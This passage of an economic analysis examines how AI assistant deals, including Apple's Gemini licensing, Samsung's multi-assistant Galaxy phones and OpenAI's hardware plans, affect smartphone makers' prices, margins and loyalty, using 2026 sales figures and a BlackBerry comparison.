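| Offer several assistants (Samsung) | Google pays Samsung | Gemini, Perplexity, Bixby | The company behind each assistant | Samsung can change the default, but users would miss their history |
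| Build the model (Google's Pixel, Xiaomi) | The maker pays for research and computing | The maker's own | The maker | There is no outside model supplier to replace |
| Build the device (OpenAI) | Buyers pay OpenAI | OpenAI's | OpenAI | OpenAI can change factories and parts suppliers |

### What Apple pays Google

Google and Apple gave no price when they announced their multi-year agreement on 12 January 2026. Two months earlier, Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025) had reported the usual figure of $1 billion a year, citing unnamed people. The Financial Times later put the total at "several billion dollars" over time, and the investor Gene Munster estimated $5 billion, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Google Gemini Deal Could Be Worth $5 Billion* (2026). These figures are consistent if the contract lasts about five years.

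Apple pays Google a billion dollars a year to license the model that powers the new Siri, which is about 67 cents for each iPhone in use, or $4 for each one sold. MacRumors' *Here's How Much Apple is Paying Google to Power the New Siri* (2025) contrasts this with the $20 billion that Google paid Apple for search in 2022. On these figures, Apple still receives about $20 from Google for every dollar it pays.

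Apple probably got a low price because it had a choice of suppliers. Anthropic's model would have cost $1.5 billion a year, according to a CNET story reposted in APH Networks' *Apple to Reportedly Pay Google $1 Billion a Year*. That figure is third-hand, but the economic theory of complements predicts a low price when several companies sell similar models.

Google may have wanted more than the fee. Fortune (2026) suggests that the deal gives Google access to about 1.5 billion iPhone users and perhaps a share of what they spend through Siri. Neither Apple nor Google has announced such a share.

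### Where Siri's models run

Siri uses a family of five models. Apple describes them as follows.

| Model | Where it runs | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | General on-device tasks, with 3 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On Apple's most capable devices | Expressive voices and dictation, with 20 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers | Most requests that need a server |
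| ADM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's data centres | Complex reasoning and tasks with several steps |

A program called the System Orchestrator chooses a model for each request based on its difficulty and how much personal information it requires. For current events, Siri uses Apple's own World Knowledge Service instead of Google Search.

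Google contributed mainly to the training. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, said that Apple trained the first four models on its own data and refined them with answers from Google's best Gemini models, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). In this process, called *distillation*, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one and can then run without it. If Google stopped cooperating, those four models would still work on Apple's hardware, though the contract may limit what Apple could do with them. Cloud Pro would need a new data centre, and Apple would have to find another large model to help train the next generation.

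The larger on-device model is also an attempt to make hardware matter. A 20-billion-parameter model wouldn't normally fit in a phone's working memory, so Apple keeps it in storage and loads only the parts that suit a request, with between 1 and 4 billion parameters active at a time. Loading from storage is too slow to change parts for every word, so the model selects them at the start and changes them only occasionally. Because the model needs Apple's most capable chips, it gives owners of older iPhones a reason to upgrade, as Dubach predicted. It could also give Apple a lead over other brands, but only if buyers notice the better voices and dictation.

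Cloud Pro sends iPhone owners' hardest requests to computers that Google owns. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes protections meant to prevent Google from reading those requests. An iPhone sends a request only to server software that Apple has approved with a cryptographic signature. Apple keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system, the servers don't retain requests after answering them, and outside researchers can inspect the software.

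Apple therefore keeps the customer relationship, but it gets less data than an assistant company normally would. Apple says it doesn't train these models on users' private data or interactions. In September it added a setting that lets people choose to share data to improve the models (Miller, 2026, *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*). If few people turn it on, Apple will learn more slowly from Siri's mistakes than an assistant company that trains on its users' conversations.

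### Siri AI's release

Apple released a test version of Siri AI in English with iOS 27 on 14 September, and promised French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish for October (Apple, 2026). The assistant can search personal data, read the screen and draft text. In the Camera app, it can also split a restaurant bill and help friends pay each other. A separate Siri app keeps past conversations in the owner's iCloud account and syncs them across Apple devices, which makes it harder for the owner to switch from an iPhone.

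The release didn't reach everyone. Holt (2026) noted in *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27* that Apple was still working out availability in China and the EU.

Apple's own graders preferred the new AFM 3 Cloud model's answers to those of the 2025 server model on 64.7% of test prompts, preferred the older model's on 8.7%, and had no preference on the rest. Cloud Pro raised overall satisfaction with text answers by roughly another 10%. But Apple compared the models only with its own earlier ones, not with rivals such as ChatGPT, which iPhone owners can open just as easily.

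In *iOS and iPadOS 27* (2026), Federico Viticci, a longtime reviewer of Apple's software, considers Siri's models worse than the competition and can't see them replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple factual questions. His experience is hard to reconcile with Subramanya's description of Cloud Pro's quality as "similar to Gemini frontier models". He still calls Siri AI "a breath of fresh air" because it comes with the phone, knows about its owner and can act in the apps people use every day. His review supports Evans's old argument that context is harder to copy than a model. It also suggests that Siri would struggle if other assistants had the same access.

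Apple's suppliers include news publishers as well as Google. The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool* reports that Apple has agreed to pay several publishers from a fixed pool, according to how much of their reporting Siri uses. Apple is assembling its assistant much as it assembles a phone, from parts that other companies make, which keeps spending low. Thompson observed in Stratechery that this approach suits a company that doesn't want to spend billions on data centres, since iPhone owners can still reach other companies' expensive models through an app.

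### How much Apple depends on Google

The columnist Parmy Olson warned in June that Apple was relying too much on Google, a competitor, and giving it leverage (Olson, 2026, *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google*). Google could raise its price or keep its best technology for Android.

A higher price from Google would do Apple little harm. If Anthropic still offers a comparable model for $1.5 billion a year, moving Siri to it costs Apple a one-time $1 billion, and the next contract lasts three years, then leaving Google would cost Apple $5.5 billion over those years. Google could therefore charge at most about $1.8 billion a year before leaving became cheaper for Apple. The increase would add about $3 to the cost of each iPhone sold.

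Getting a worse assistant than its rivals would cost a phone maker much more than a price rise. In the pricing model, suppose the leading maker has a $150 lead when every phone has the same assistant. If Google gave rival phones a version worth $30 more to each buyer, the lead would shrink to $120 and the leader's profit would fall from $133 to $120 per buyer in the market. That is a loss of about $20 for each phone it was selling, several times the cost of a price rise.

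Google has reasons not to do this. If Safari searches bring in about $56 billion a year, Google keeps about $36 billion after paying Apple, and it wouldn't want to risk that to sell a few more Pixels. Apple could also switch to another supplier as long as Anthropic, OpenAI and others make good models. The code that Nicolas described, which could replace the server model behind Siri, would make switching easier. Olson's warning would become more serious if Google's models became much better than everyone else's.

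Eddy Cue told the court that Google's payments under the search agreement had discouraged Apple from building a search engine, according to PPC Land. Access to a good Google model for $1 billion a year could also discourage Apple from developing its own, because it would be hard to justify spending far more each year. Apple would keep its researchers and continue adapting Google's work, but it might gradually lose the ability to do without Google's model.

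### Several assistants on a Galaxy

A Google executive testified in April 2025 that Google had begun paying Samsung that January to carry Gemini. Perplexity and Microsoft had also approached Samsung. The court kept the amount Google pays secret, but a government lawyer called the monthly total "enormous", which could describe a wide range of payments. For the roughly 240 million phones Samsung sells in a year, Google would pay about $290 million annually at 10 cents per phone per month, or $2.9 billion at $1.

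In February 2026 Samsung announced that Perplexity would join Gemini and Bixby on the Galaxy S26, with its own wake phrase, "Hey Plex". Samsung justified the choice with internal research in which nearly eight in ten users relied on more than two kinds of AI agent. According to Apptopia, however, most people use one chatbot app, so many Galaxy owners will probably ignore at least one of the three.

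A second outside assistant is useful to Samsung even if few people open it. Perplexity's presence shows Google that Samsung could promote another company, and since the search ruling Google can't use its other apps to prevent that. Samsung's April 2025 search agreement with Google already let Samsung choose, device by device, which places on the phone to give Google Search in return for payment, according to PPC Land. Samsung could sell places for assistants in the same way, with one company getting the power button and another a wake phrase.

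Selling the places separately would probably bring in less money at first. Suppose the power button is worth $5 per phone to Google and $2 to Perplexity, while a promoted wake phrase is worth $1 to Google and $2 to Perplexity. If Samsung auctions them together, Google values the pair at $6 and wins by paying just over Perplexity's $4. If Samsung auctions them separately, Google gets the button for about $2 and Perplexity gets the phrase for about $1, so Samsung earns about $3. With two bidders, separate auctions like these never bring in more than a joint one. But winning the phrase would give Perplexity users on Galaxy phones, so it could make a stronger bid the next year. If it lost both places, it might not bid again, and Samsung's income would then fall much further.

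This is a better position than Samsung had with Android, which it couldn't replace. It is still weaker than Apple's, because Google and Perplexity keep their users' history.

### The menu inside Siri

Apple's menu of assistants is short and easy to miss. In the test version of iOS 27 that Mendes tried, the owner had to hold down the Siri app's text box, tap "Ask…" and then pick ChatGPT, the only assistant listed.

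Before Apple's June event, there were rumours that a system called Siri Extensions would add more assistants to Siri. *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* (Pritchard, 2026) notes that Apple didn't announce it, but unpublished code in iOS 27 contains much of what such a system would need. *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (MacRumors, 2026) reports that one part, Model Delegation, lets Claude appear inside Siri just as ChatGPT does. Apple still hadn't opened this to the public on 15 September, according to Nicolas.

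A menu of assistants increases competition because it makes rivals easy to try. Someone who has to download an app, create an account and explain everything again will usually stay with a familiar assistant. If another is two taps away, they can compare its answer to the same question in a few seconds. Trying a rival can change people's minds, as it did for many of the Google users who were paid to try Bing. Assistant companies then have to improve their products or pay more for the top place on the menu, and the device maker benefits either way.

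Cue testified that a choice screen for search engines wouldn't matter until "one of the choices is actually really valuable", as quoted by PPC Land. Many people already think one of the AI assistants is that valuable.

That is also the danger for Apple, because people who compare Siri with ChatGPT inside Siri may learn that they prefer ChatGPT, which they can get on any phone. In the pricing model, the maker that starts with a $300 lead gets half of it from its own assistant. If it adds a menu of assistants, and a third of buyers discover that an outside one, also available on the rival phone, suits them just as well, its lead falls to $150 for those buyers and to $250 on average. Its price then drops from $650 to $633, and its profit from $208 to $181 per buyer in the market.

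A phone maker might lose more by not offering a menu of assistants. If people already know they prefer ChatGPT, hiding it won't change their minds and could send some of them to another phone. A menu does the most damage when the maker's own assistant sells phones mainly because people haven't tried anything else. Few people buy iPhones for Siri, so Apple has little to lose by letting them compare assistants, and Samsung has even less to lose with Bixby.

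How a phone maker offers outside assistants affects how much users learn about them. An extension shows the user the name "Claude", and the user may well install Claude on their next phone. If Apple instead replaced the server model behind Siri with Claude, it could use Claude's technology while the owner kept talking to Siri. Apple could use extensions to satisfy people who want a particular assistant, and the option of replacing Siri's model to bargain with Google. Putting ChatGPT behind a long press, where many people will never find it, looks like a compromise between offering a choice and advertising it.

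### What an in-house model costs

Google can put its own model in Pixel phones because it would have built the model anyway. The same research supports its search engine, cloud business and Gemini app. Alphabet spent about $91 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, while Pixel had roughly 1% of the world smartphone market. Covering all that spending through Pixel sales would add about $7,000 to the price of each phone.

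Google's ownership of Gemini gives Pixel less of a lead than one might expect, because Google also supplies Gemini to Samsung and helps Apple, so most of what it builds ends up on competing phones. Google could keep the best features for Pixel, but it earns far more by reaching billions of people than by selling a few million extra phones. A device maker that owns a model and depends more on phone profits than Google does would have a stronger reason to keep the model exclusive.

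Xiaomi is closer to that position. In March 2025 it expected to spend about 30 billion yuan on research that year, around a quarter of it on AI. The AI portion is about $1 billion, roughly what Apple reportedly pays Google. Xiaomi sold about 165 million phones in 2025, so this works out to roughly $6 per phone. In 2024 its phones sold for about $160 on average and brought in about $20 each after the cost of making them. Six dollars is a large share of that, although the research also serves Xiaomi's cars and household appliances.

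Chinese rivals are spending heavily too. Honor, which sells fewer than half as many phones as Xiaomi, promised in March 2025 to invest $10 billion in AI over five years. That money is meant for much more than a language model for phones, and Honor may not spend all of it. But if it does spend $2 billion a year, phone sales alone are unlikely to cover it.

Smaller brands face a higher cost per phone, because training a model costs the same however many phones use it. A maker that spent $1 billion and sold 5 million phones a year would need another $200 from each buyer. It couldn't charge that much unless its assistant was far better than the free ones people can install.

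A small brand can instead start with an *open-weight model*, whose developer publishes its parameters for others to use. Alibaba and DeepSeek in China both publish capable ones. DeepSeek put the cost of its V3 model's final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Adapting a published model should usually cost less than training one from scratch.

The brand would still have to pay for computing every time someone used the assistant. If an owner made 20 requests a day at a twentieth of a cent each, that would come to $3.65 a year, or about $13 over the 3.5 years that people keep a phone. One longer task a day at 5 cents would raise the total to about $77. These prices are guesses, but they show why a maker might prefer to run the model on the phone, where the owner pays for the chip and the electricity. They also help to explain why Samsung prefers an arrangement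 in which Google covers the computing costs and pays Samsung as well.

A smaller phone brand can afford a decent assistant of its own but not a leading one. Adapting an open-weight model protects the brand from a supplier's demands and keeps customers' history in its own system, but gives it almost no lead over rivals, who can download the same model.

### OpenAI's devices

OpenAI bought io, a hardware start-up founded by Apple's former design chief Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion in 2025. OpenAI's first hardware product, which reached customers in July 2026, was Codex Micro, a small keypad for programmers made with the keyboard company Work Louder.

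OpenAI's first consumer device is known mainly from reports. *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) summarises what people familiar with the project told Bloomberg. They described a portable, rechargeable speaker with a camera and other sensors. It would play music, control household appliances, answer messages and learn about its owner from sources such as email. Some of its parts would move on their own to make it seem alive. OpenAI reportedly calls it a computer built for AI, not a speaker. The company has announced less, though it told a court in February 2026 that its first device wouldn't reach customers before the end of February 2027.

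OpenAI may also be developing a phone. The supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported in April 2026 that it was working with the chip companies Qualcomm and MediaTek on one built around agents instead of apps. Kuo's reports rely on sources at suppliers, and companies often develop products they never sell. A phone would challenge Apple more directly than a speaker, since people could buy it instead of an iPhone. It would also need the apps that people expect, which Samsung's Tizen phones failed to offer.

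Apple has sued OpenAI, alleging that it took trade secrets. To win such a case, a company generally has to show that the information was valuable because it was secret, that it took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the other side obtained or used it improperly. Hiring a rival's engineers isn't enough to prove misuse. California, where both companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that forbid people to work for a competitor, so trade-secret law is one of the few ways a company can limit what departing employees take with them. If Apple wins, a court could stop OpenAI from using particular designs or methods, which could delay a device, but it would be unlikely to keep OpenAI out of hardware.

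The suit is also weak evidence against the idea that hardware has become a commodity. Apple is presumably trying to protect knowledge that it thinks competitors can't easily get elsewhere. But it might also be suing to discourage other employees from leaving, and phone buyers may not care about the secrets at issue.

### Why an assistant company would build hardware

If phones are becoming interchangeable, OpenAI could leave making them to other companies and profit from ChatGPT. That works only if those companies let ChatGPT do what its users want. Phones can still be a barrier to an assistant company even if buyers see them as commodities, because one operating system or another controls access to nearly every phone. Fadell explained OpenAI's device by saying the company needs its own source of context. The EU's rules for Android may reduce that need, but they don't apply in the United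 States.

Hardware could help OpenAI even if few people buy it. In the earlier auction, a search company that has no other way to reach people will pay a high price for the default. An assistant company with its own device can more credibly refuse a bad offer, just as Bixby may have helped Samsung bargain with Google. A speaker would give OpenAI only a little of this bargaining power, since few people would give up their phone for one, but a phone would give it more.

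OpenAI's approach to supplying other companies fits this account. It deliberately declined to provide the model behind the new Siri, according to a Financial Times report described by 9to5Mac. As Apple's supplier, it would have earned a fee, but hundreds of millions of people would have used its technology without seeing its name. It might have accepted if it expected profit to go to whoever had the best model. OpenAI, like Apple, seems to think the relationship with users is worth more.

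Another reason comes from Christensen's theory, in which a company that designs all the parts together has an advantage while a product isn't yet good enough. Phones have been good enough for years, but nobody has made a screenless AI device that many people want to use all day. OpenAI could therefore expect phones to become commodities and still think that a new kind of device needs careful design. It paid $6.5 billion for io, which would make little sense if it thought a speaker from any factory would do.

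Amazon lost money on its devices, but OpenAI has an advantage that Amazon lacked, because people already pay for its assistant. Suppose OpenAI loses $50 on each speaker, and a $20-a-month subscriber stays six months longer because of it. If running the assistant costs $10 a month, OpenAI gains $60 from those months and comes out $10 ahead. If most of the speakers go to people who would have kept their subscriptions anyway, it loses nearly $50 per speaker.

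If OpenAI's own hardware succeeded, it would create a problem with other device makers. A phone maker may be as unhappy as Sonos was to depend on an assistant whose owner sells a competing device. Samsung already accepts this from Google because it has no good substitute for Android, but it has several for ChatGPT. Selling hardware could therefore make it harder for OpenAI to get a good place on other companies' devices.

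## Sales, prices and margins so far

If shared assistants were already commoditising phones, four signs should appear in company accounts and market data. Price gaps between brands would shrink, and more owners would switch brands when they bought a new phone. The *gross margin* on phones, the share of the price left after the cost of making them, would fall. Service income would grow more slowly.

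The figures for 2026 are unusually hard to interpret because memory chips became scarce. AI data centres need huge amounts of memory, and Samsung told investors that phone memory has been in short supply since late 2025 (박 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 스마트폰 최상위 모델에 무게…메모리값 상승 대응"*). Telecompaper's *Smartphone market contracts by record 22% in Q3 after jump in prices* reports that shipments fell 22% in the September quarter, the largest fall the research firm IDC had ever recorded. Counterpoint's first estimate was a 20% fall, to the lowest level in 14 years (Singh (2026), in *Global Smartphone Shipments Hit a New Low with 20% YoY Decline*).

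Phone makers' revenue rose 3% from a year earlier to $114 billion, even though shipments fell sharply (Lee, 2026, *Global smartphone revenue rises despite sharp shipment decline*). The average phone sold for a record $442, up 27% (황, 2026, *애플, 3분기 글로벌 스마트폰 매출 점유율 50%⋯역대 최고*).

A brand's average selling price can rise even if it doesn't raise any prices. A brand that sells 50 phones at $200 and 50 at $600 has an average price of $400. If it sells only 25 of the $200 phones and still sells 50 at $600, the average rises to $467.

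### Apple's fiscal 2026

Apple released Siri AI 12 days before its fiscal year ended on 26 September 2026. For nearly all of that year, the iPhone's own assistant was weak, and the assistants people used most were apps available on any phone. Even so, iPhone revenue grew 21% to $254.1 billion, according to *Apple Q4 financials* (Evans, 2026). Apple (2026) reported record total revenue of $479 billion, and its net income rose 18% to $132 billion, according to *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (Xinhua, 2026).

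Greater China is the most telling region because iPhones in mainland China still lacked Apple's AI features in June, while local rivals had assistants of their own. Even so, Apple's sales in the region grew 28% over the year, which suggests that people there were not choosing phones for their assistants. But that figure includes Hong Kong, Taiwan and products other than phones. The growth may also partly reflect prices, because Counterpoint Research (2026) found that Apple kept its prices stable in the June quarter while Android brands raised theirs, which made iPhones better value by comparison.

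Apple's gross margin for the September quarter was 47.9%, but this combines two very different businesses. The table separates them. Its sales and costs come from Apple's filings for the six months to March and the nine months to June, and the September figures come from Voorhees (2026), *Apple Reports Q4 2026 Revenue of $114.5 Billion*.

| Quarter ending | Product margin | Product margin a year earlier | Service margin | Service growth |
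|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 40.7% | 39.3% | 76.5% | 14% |
| March 2026 | 38.7% | 35.9% | 76.7% | 16% |
| June 2026 | 40.1% | 34.5% | 75.6% | 12% |
| September 2026 | 37.2% | about 36% | 76.0% | 10% |

Tariff refunds added about two percentage points to Apple's overall margin in the June quarter, according to the company, and about one in the September quarter. If the refunds all belong to products, the product margin without them was about 37% in the June quarter and just under 36% in the September quarter. On that basis, Apple's hardware margin rose for most of the year and ended it roughly where it had been a year earlier.

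Apple expects its overall margin to fall, though, to between 45% and 46% in the December quarter from 48.2% a year before. Jonny Evans attributes the lower forecast to memory prices and the cost of rolling out Siri AI. Each percentage point is worth about $1.5 billion at Apple's forecast revenue. If Siri accounts for even one point of the fall, running it for a quarter costs more than Apple reportedly pays Google in a year. A device maker can evidently lose profit to AI even if phone prices don't fall, because it has to spend more to keep up. Apple's research spending also rose by 32%, to $45.8 billion.

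### Samsung and Xiaomi

Samsung's mobile and networks business lost 0.6 trillion won (about $450 million) in the September quarter, according to *삼성전자 DX, 두 분기 연속 적자…스마트폰 6천억원·가전 2천억원 손실* (박, 2026). It had also lost money in the June quarter. In the September quarter a year earlier, it made a profit of 3.6 trillion won, according to *三星三季度净利增逾5倍，手机业务亏损4亿美元* (凤凰网, 2026).

Samsung's phone revenue rose by 14% and its average price by 21%, on Counterpoint's figures, so weak demand for Galaxy phones didn't cause the fall in profit. If phones accounted for the whole change in profit, Samsung went from earning about $43 on each phone to losing about $8, even though the average price rose by $63. In that case, its cost per phone must have risen by more than $100, partly because more of its customers bought expensive models.

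Samsung as a whole had its best quarter ever. Its chip division, which makes memory, earned 106.5 trillion won (about $80 billion), roughly 15 times as much as a year earlier. So AI did move profit away from phones in 2026, but to memory chips, the bottleneck in Teece's terms, rather than to assistants.

Xiaomi faced a similar squeeze but had no memory business to offset it. It shipped 30.7 million phones in the September quarter, down from 43.3 million, yet its phone revenue fell by less than 1%, according to GeekRadar's *Xiaomi shipped 12.6 million fewer phones* (2026). Its gross margin on phones was 9.2%, according to 每日经济新闻's *小米三季度手机平均售价同比增长39.8% 创历史新高* (2026), compared with 11.1% a year earlier. Company-wide net profit fell 68%, which Yicai Global's *Xiaomi’s Third-Quarter Profit Plunges 68% as Memory Chip Costs Keep Rising* (2026) attributes mainly to component costs and tougher competition.

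Xiaomi's percentage margin fell, but its gross profit on the average phone rose from about 118 yuan in 2025 to about 137 yuan in 2026, because the 9.2% margin was earned on a much higher price. Its problem was that it sold far fewer phones. Any maker that passes on a higher cost yuan for yuan will report a lower percentage margin, even if its pricing power hasn't changed.

Owning an assistant didn't protect Xiaomi. According to *小米Q3财报出炉* (杨, 2026), more than 30% of Xiaomi's research spending in the first nine months of 2026 was related to AI, and it released new models of its own in September. Its president, Lu Weibing, said the company would rely on new features and a more expensive range to get customers to accept higher prices.

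OPPO and vivo did worse, with revenue down 26% and 22%. Neither publishes accounts, so any estimate of industry profit shares is rough. If iPhones earn Apple's average product margin, they brought in about $21 billion of gross profit in the quarter. Xiaomi's phones brought in about $0.6 billion before research and marketing costs, and Samsung's phone business lost money. Apple probably took more than four-fifths of phone makers' total profit.

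### Price gaps between brands

| Maker | Average price, September quarter 2025 | Average price, September quarter 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | $866 | $1,031 | $165 |
| Samsung | $304 | $367 | $63 |
| Xiaomi | $159 | $223 | $64 |

Apple's 2026 figure is Counterpoint's estimate, reported in TecStudio's *Apple fica com metade da receita global de smartphones no 3º trimestre* (2026), and its 2025 figure is calculated from the 19% rise. Samsung's 2025 price is from Counterpoint Research (2025). Xiaomi's prices are from すまほん!!'s *シャオミ、スマホ出荷29%減。それでも売上ほぼ横ばいのカラクリ* (2026), converted at the same exchange rate for both years.

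Samsung and Xiaomi are a good pair to compare because both sell Android phones with Gemini outside China. Samsung's average price was 91% above Xiaomi's in 2025 and 65% above it in 2026, but the gap in dollars hardly moved from about $145. In the pricing model, a cost that both makers share raises both prices by the same amount, so the percentage gap shrinks even without commoditisation. The actual prices fit this pattern partly by luck, since Xiaomi's average also rose because it shipped fewer cheap phones and sold a larger share of its phones in mainland China.

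Android phone makers, which share an operating system, had similar prices for years before memory prices rose. OPPO's average price in 2025 was $254, only $50 below Samsung's. A shared assistant therefore had less of a price gap to remove.

The price gap between Apple and Samsung grew from about $560 to about $660, whereas commoditisation should narrow it. *Apple takes half of global smartphone revenue as iPhone prices climb* (Caruana, 2026) reports that Apple raised prices on the iPhone 18 Pro and on older models, and that its shipments fell by only 1%. Tarun Pathak of Counterpoint concludes that Apple can pass on memory costs without losing many customers.

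Pathak is probably right, but the average overstates the effect because Apple launched no new basic iPhone that quarter, so buyers of new models had to choose a Pro. Counterpoint also expected supply to limit sales more than demand would. In a shortage, a company that can secure memory will gain sales relative to one that can't, whatever buyers think of its brand.

Average prices are also a poor measure of a brand's premium, because the typical iPhone isn't competing with the typical Galaxy. The fairest comparison would track what people paid, after discounts, for phones with similar hardware, such as an iPhone Pro and a Galaxy Ultra. Apple's position among expensive phones is at least consistent with a strong premium. It sold 65% of phones priced above $600 in the first half of 2026, according to iClarified's *Apple Captures 65% of Premium Smartphone Market as Segment Hits Record High* (2026).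 Revenue from phones costing $1,000 or more nearly doubled in the first quarter, to $38.2 billion (TechInsights' *Value Share* (2026)).

### Whether AI sells phones

Some people credit AI with the higher prices. RCR Wireless' *How AI phones will rewrite mobile economics* attributes all the market's expected growth to expensive phones with AI, and argues that buyers' willingness to pay for them justifies the premium. Its main evidence is that phones above $600 grew from 11% of the Chinese market in 2018 to 28% in 2024. Most of that period came before phones had generative AI, so something else must explain most of the rise. Memory costs, rather than AI, explain why prices also rose in 2026 for cheap phones with few AI features.

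Surveys give little support to the idea that AI sells phones. YouGov polls for the technology news site CNET asked American smartphone owners what would persuade them to upgrade. In 2024, 18% named AI features, and in 2025 11% did, far behind price and battery life. The 17% in Dubach's figures for spring 2026 comes from a different question, so it doesn't show a recovery.

In a December 2024 survey by SellCell, a website that compares offers for used phones, 73% of iPhone owners who had tried Apple's AI features thought the features added little or nothing, and 87% of Samsung owners thought the same of Galaxy AI. SellCell makes money when people trade in their phones, but it has no obvious reason to play down AI. Both surveys predate Siri AI, and people are bad at predicting whether they will want something they haven't used.

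The Nubia M153, the phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant, is limited evidence that some people will buy a phone for its assistant. The first 30,000 sold out, according to RCR Wireless. But people in China buy hundreds of millions of phones a year, so enthusiasts alone could account for those sales.

Google's Pixel phones have the company's best integration of Gemini, but their share of the American market fell slightly in the September quarter despite the launch of the Pixel 11 (Klaehne, 2026, *Q3 2026 US Smartphone Shipments Fell 9% YoY*).

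### Loyalty and switching

In the same SellCell survey, 79% of iPhone owners planned to buy another iPhone, down from 92% in 2021. Samsung's figure fell from 74% to 67%. About 17% of iPhone owners said they would switch to Samsung for better AI features, and 10% of Samsung owners said they would switch to an iPhone for the same reason.

These answers would be alarming for Apple if people acted on them. By the formula for repeat purchases, a fall from 92% to 79% would cut the average unbroken run of iPhones from about twelve to fewer than five. But it is easier to tell a survey that you might leave than to leave, and iPhone revenue then rose by 21% in fiscal 2026, which is hard to reconcile with large numbers of customers leaving.

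Apple credits "very high levels of customer satisfaction and loyalty" for a record number of devices in use, but doesn't give a loyalty rate. It counted more than 2.5 billion active devices in January, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reports Record-Setting 1Q 2026 Results* (2026). The total can grow even as the loyalty rate falls, if enough new customers arrive or people keep old devices for longer.

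Market shares are an imperfect substitute for data on how many people switched phones. Apple's share of American shipments grew from 50% to 57% in a year, while Samsung's grew from 24% to 25%. Klaehne attributes much of this to the effect of memory costs on cheap Android phones, and the figures are consistent with that. If Apple had shipped exactly as many phones as before in a market 9% smaller, its share would still have risen to about 55%. Apple's own shipments seem to have grown by about 4%, so a large move away from the iPhone seems unlikely.

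Apple's accessory figures may be a sign of weaker ties to its customers. Its share of wireless earbud revenue fell from 45% to 40%, and its watch shipments fell by about 8%. Caruana attributes the earbud decline to strong competition, and Counterpoint attributes the watch decline to higher prices and the lack of a new budget model. Neither explanation involves assistants, but owning fewer Apple watches and earbuds would still make it easier for customers to switch to another brand of phone.

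### Slower growth in services

Growth in Apple's service income slowed from 16% in the March quarter to 10% in the September quarter, and Apple expects 8% to 9% in the December quarter. This slowdown is what commoditisation would lead us to expect. Voorhees calculates that services supply 28% of Apple's sales but 44% of its gross profit, so the slowdown matters more for profit than for sales.

Lost search income can't explain much of the slowdown so far. If services had kept growing at 16%, Apple would have earned about $1.9 billion more in the September quarter. Google's search payments come to about $5 billion a quarter, so assistants would have had to cut them by more than a third in six months to account for that gap, and Gurman's December estimate shows no such fall.

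Jonny Evans attributes the forecast slowdown to exchange rates and "third-party licensing". Apple's annual reports use almost the same phrase for the part of its advertising business that includes Google's payments. Growth of 8% to 9% instead of 9.8% would mean roughly $240 million to $540 million less in the quarter, or 5% to 11% of what Google pays. A drop of that size in Google's payments is quite plausible, although exchange rates must account for some of the shortfall and Apple has other licensing partners. Any drop in Google's payments could also come from the new limits on its agreements rather than from people searching less.

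The list of services that set records in September includes cloud storage, payments and advertising, but not the App Store. Gurman's argument implies weaker app sales, but they would also be expected after the 2025 American court order that made Apple let developers send customers to outside payment pages.

### How long BlackBerry took to fall

Strong results don't prove that a company is safe. Research In Motion, which made BlackBerry phones, kept growing for almost four years after Apple began selling the iPhone in June 2007.

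| BlackBerry fiscal year, ending around 1 March | Revenue | Phones shipped | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $6.0 billion | 14 million | 51% |
| 2009 | $11.1 billion | 26 million | 46% |
| 2010 | $15.0 billion | 37 million | 44% |
| 2011 | $19.9 billion | 52 million | 44% |
| 2012 | $18.4 billion | 49 million | 36% |
| 2013 | $11.1 billion | 28 million | 31% |

By early 2011, BlackBerry's sales had more than tripled since the iPhone's first year, but its gross margin had fallen by seven points, partly because it was selling cheaper phones to ordinary consumers. Its share of American smartphone users also fell from about 43% to 30% during 2010, according to the research firm comScore, while its worldwide revenue was still growing by a third. The trouble appeared first in the United States because Americans had taken to the iPhone early.

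Apple doesn't look like BlackBerry on either measure. Excluding the tariff refunds, its product margin has held steady, and its share of the American market is rising. The lower margin it expects in December is worth watching, but memory prices alone could cause it.

BlackBerry could also grow because most people didn't yet own a smartphone, so new buyers more than replaced the customers it lost. Apple has far fewer first-time buyers to rely on. If iPhone owners began to switch to other phones, Apple's sales should fall sooner than BlackBerry's did.

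A change in phone owners' habits should show up quickly in quarterly sales, even though, as people who expect commoditisation often point out, owners replace a phone only every few years. With a 3.5-year cycle, about 29% of owners buy in a given year, so the change would take years to work through everyone who has an iPhone. But each quarter brings a new group of buyers who can act on their current habits. If all owners became less loyal overnight, and the share who buy the same brand again fell from 90% to 80%, sales to existing owners would drop by 11% in the next quarter.

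The slump weakens this test because many people have put off buying a phone. Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone Sales, Top 10 Best Sellers* (2026) reports that people are keeping their phones for longer and that the Galaxy S26 Ultra became the first phone in its price class to lead Android sales in a June quarter. Those who still buy at record prices are probably richer and more attached to their brand than those who wait, so the 2026 figures may leave out the owners most willing to treat phones as interchangeable.

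### Readings that fit the figures

ChatGPT had been available on every major phone for more than three years by September 2026, and people who bought iPhones in that time knew about it. Apple still sold more phones for more money with a weak assistant of its own, including in China, where it had the least AI to offer. These results contradict the claim that a popular assistant, offered as an ordinary app, is enough to make the iPhone interchangeable with other phones.

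The figures don't support the opposite claim either, that AI features let makers charge more. Xiaomi and Google both have capable assistants, and neither gained share in the September quarter. According to 박, Samsung plans to defend its profits in 2027 with top-end phones, better hardware and new designs, which it hopes will win customers from rivals.

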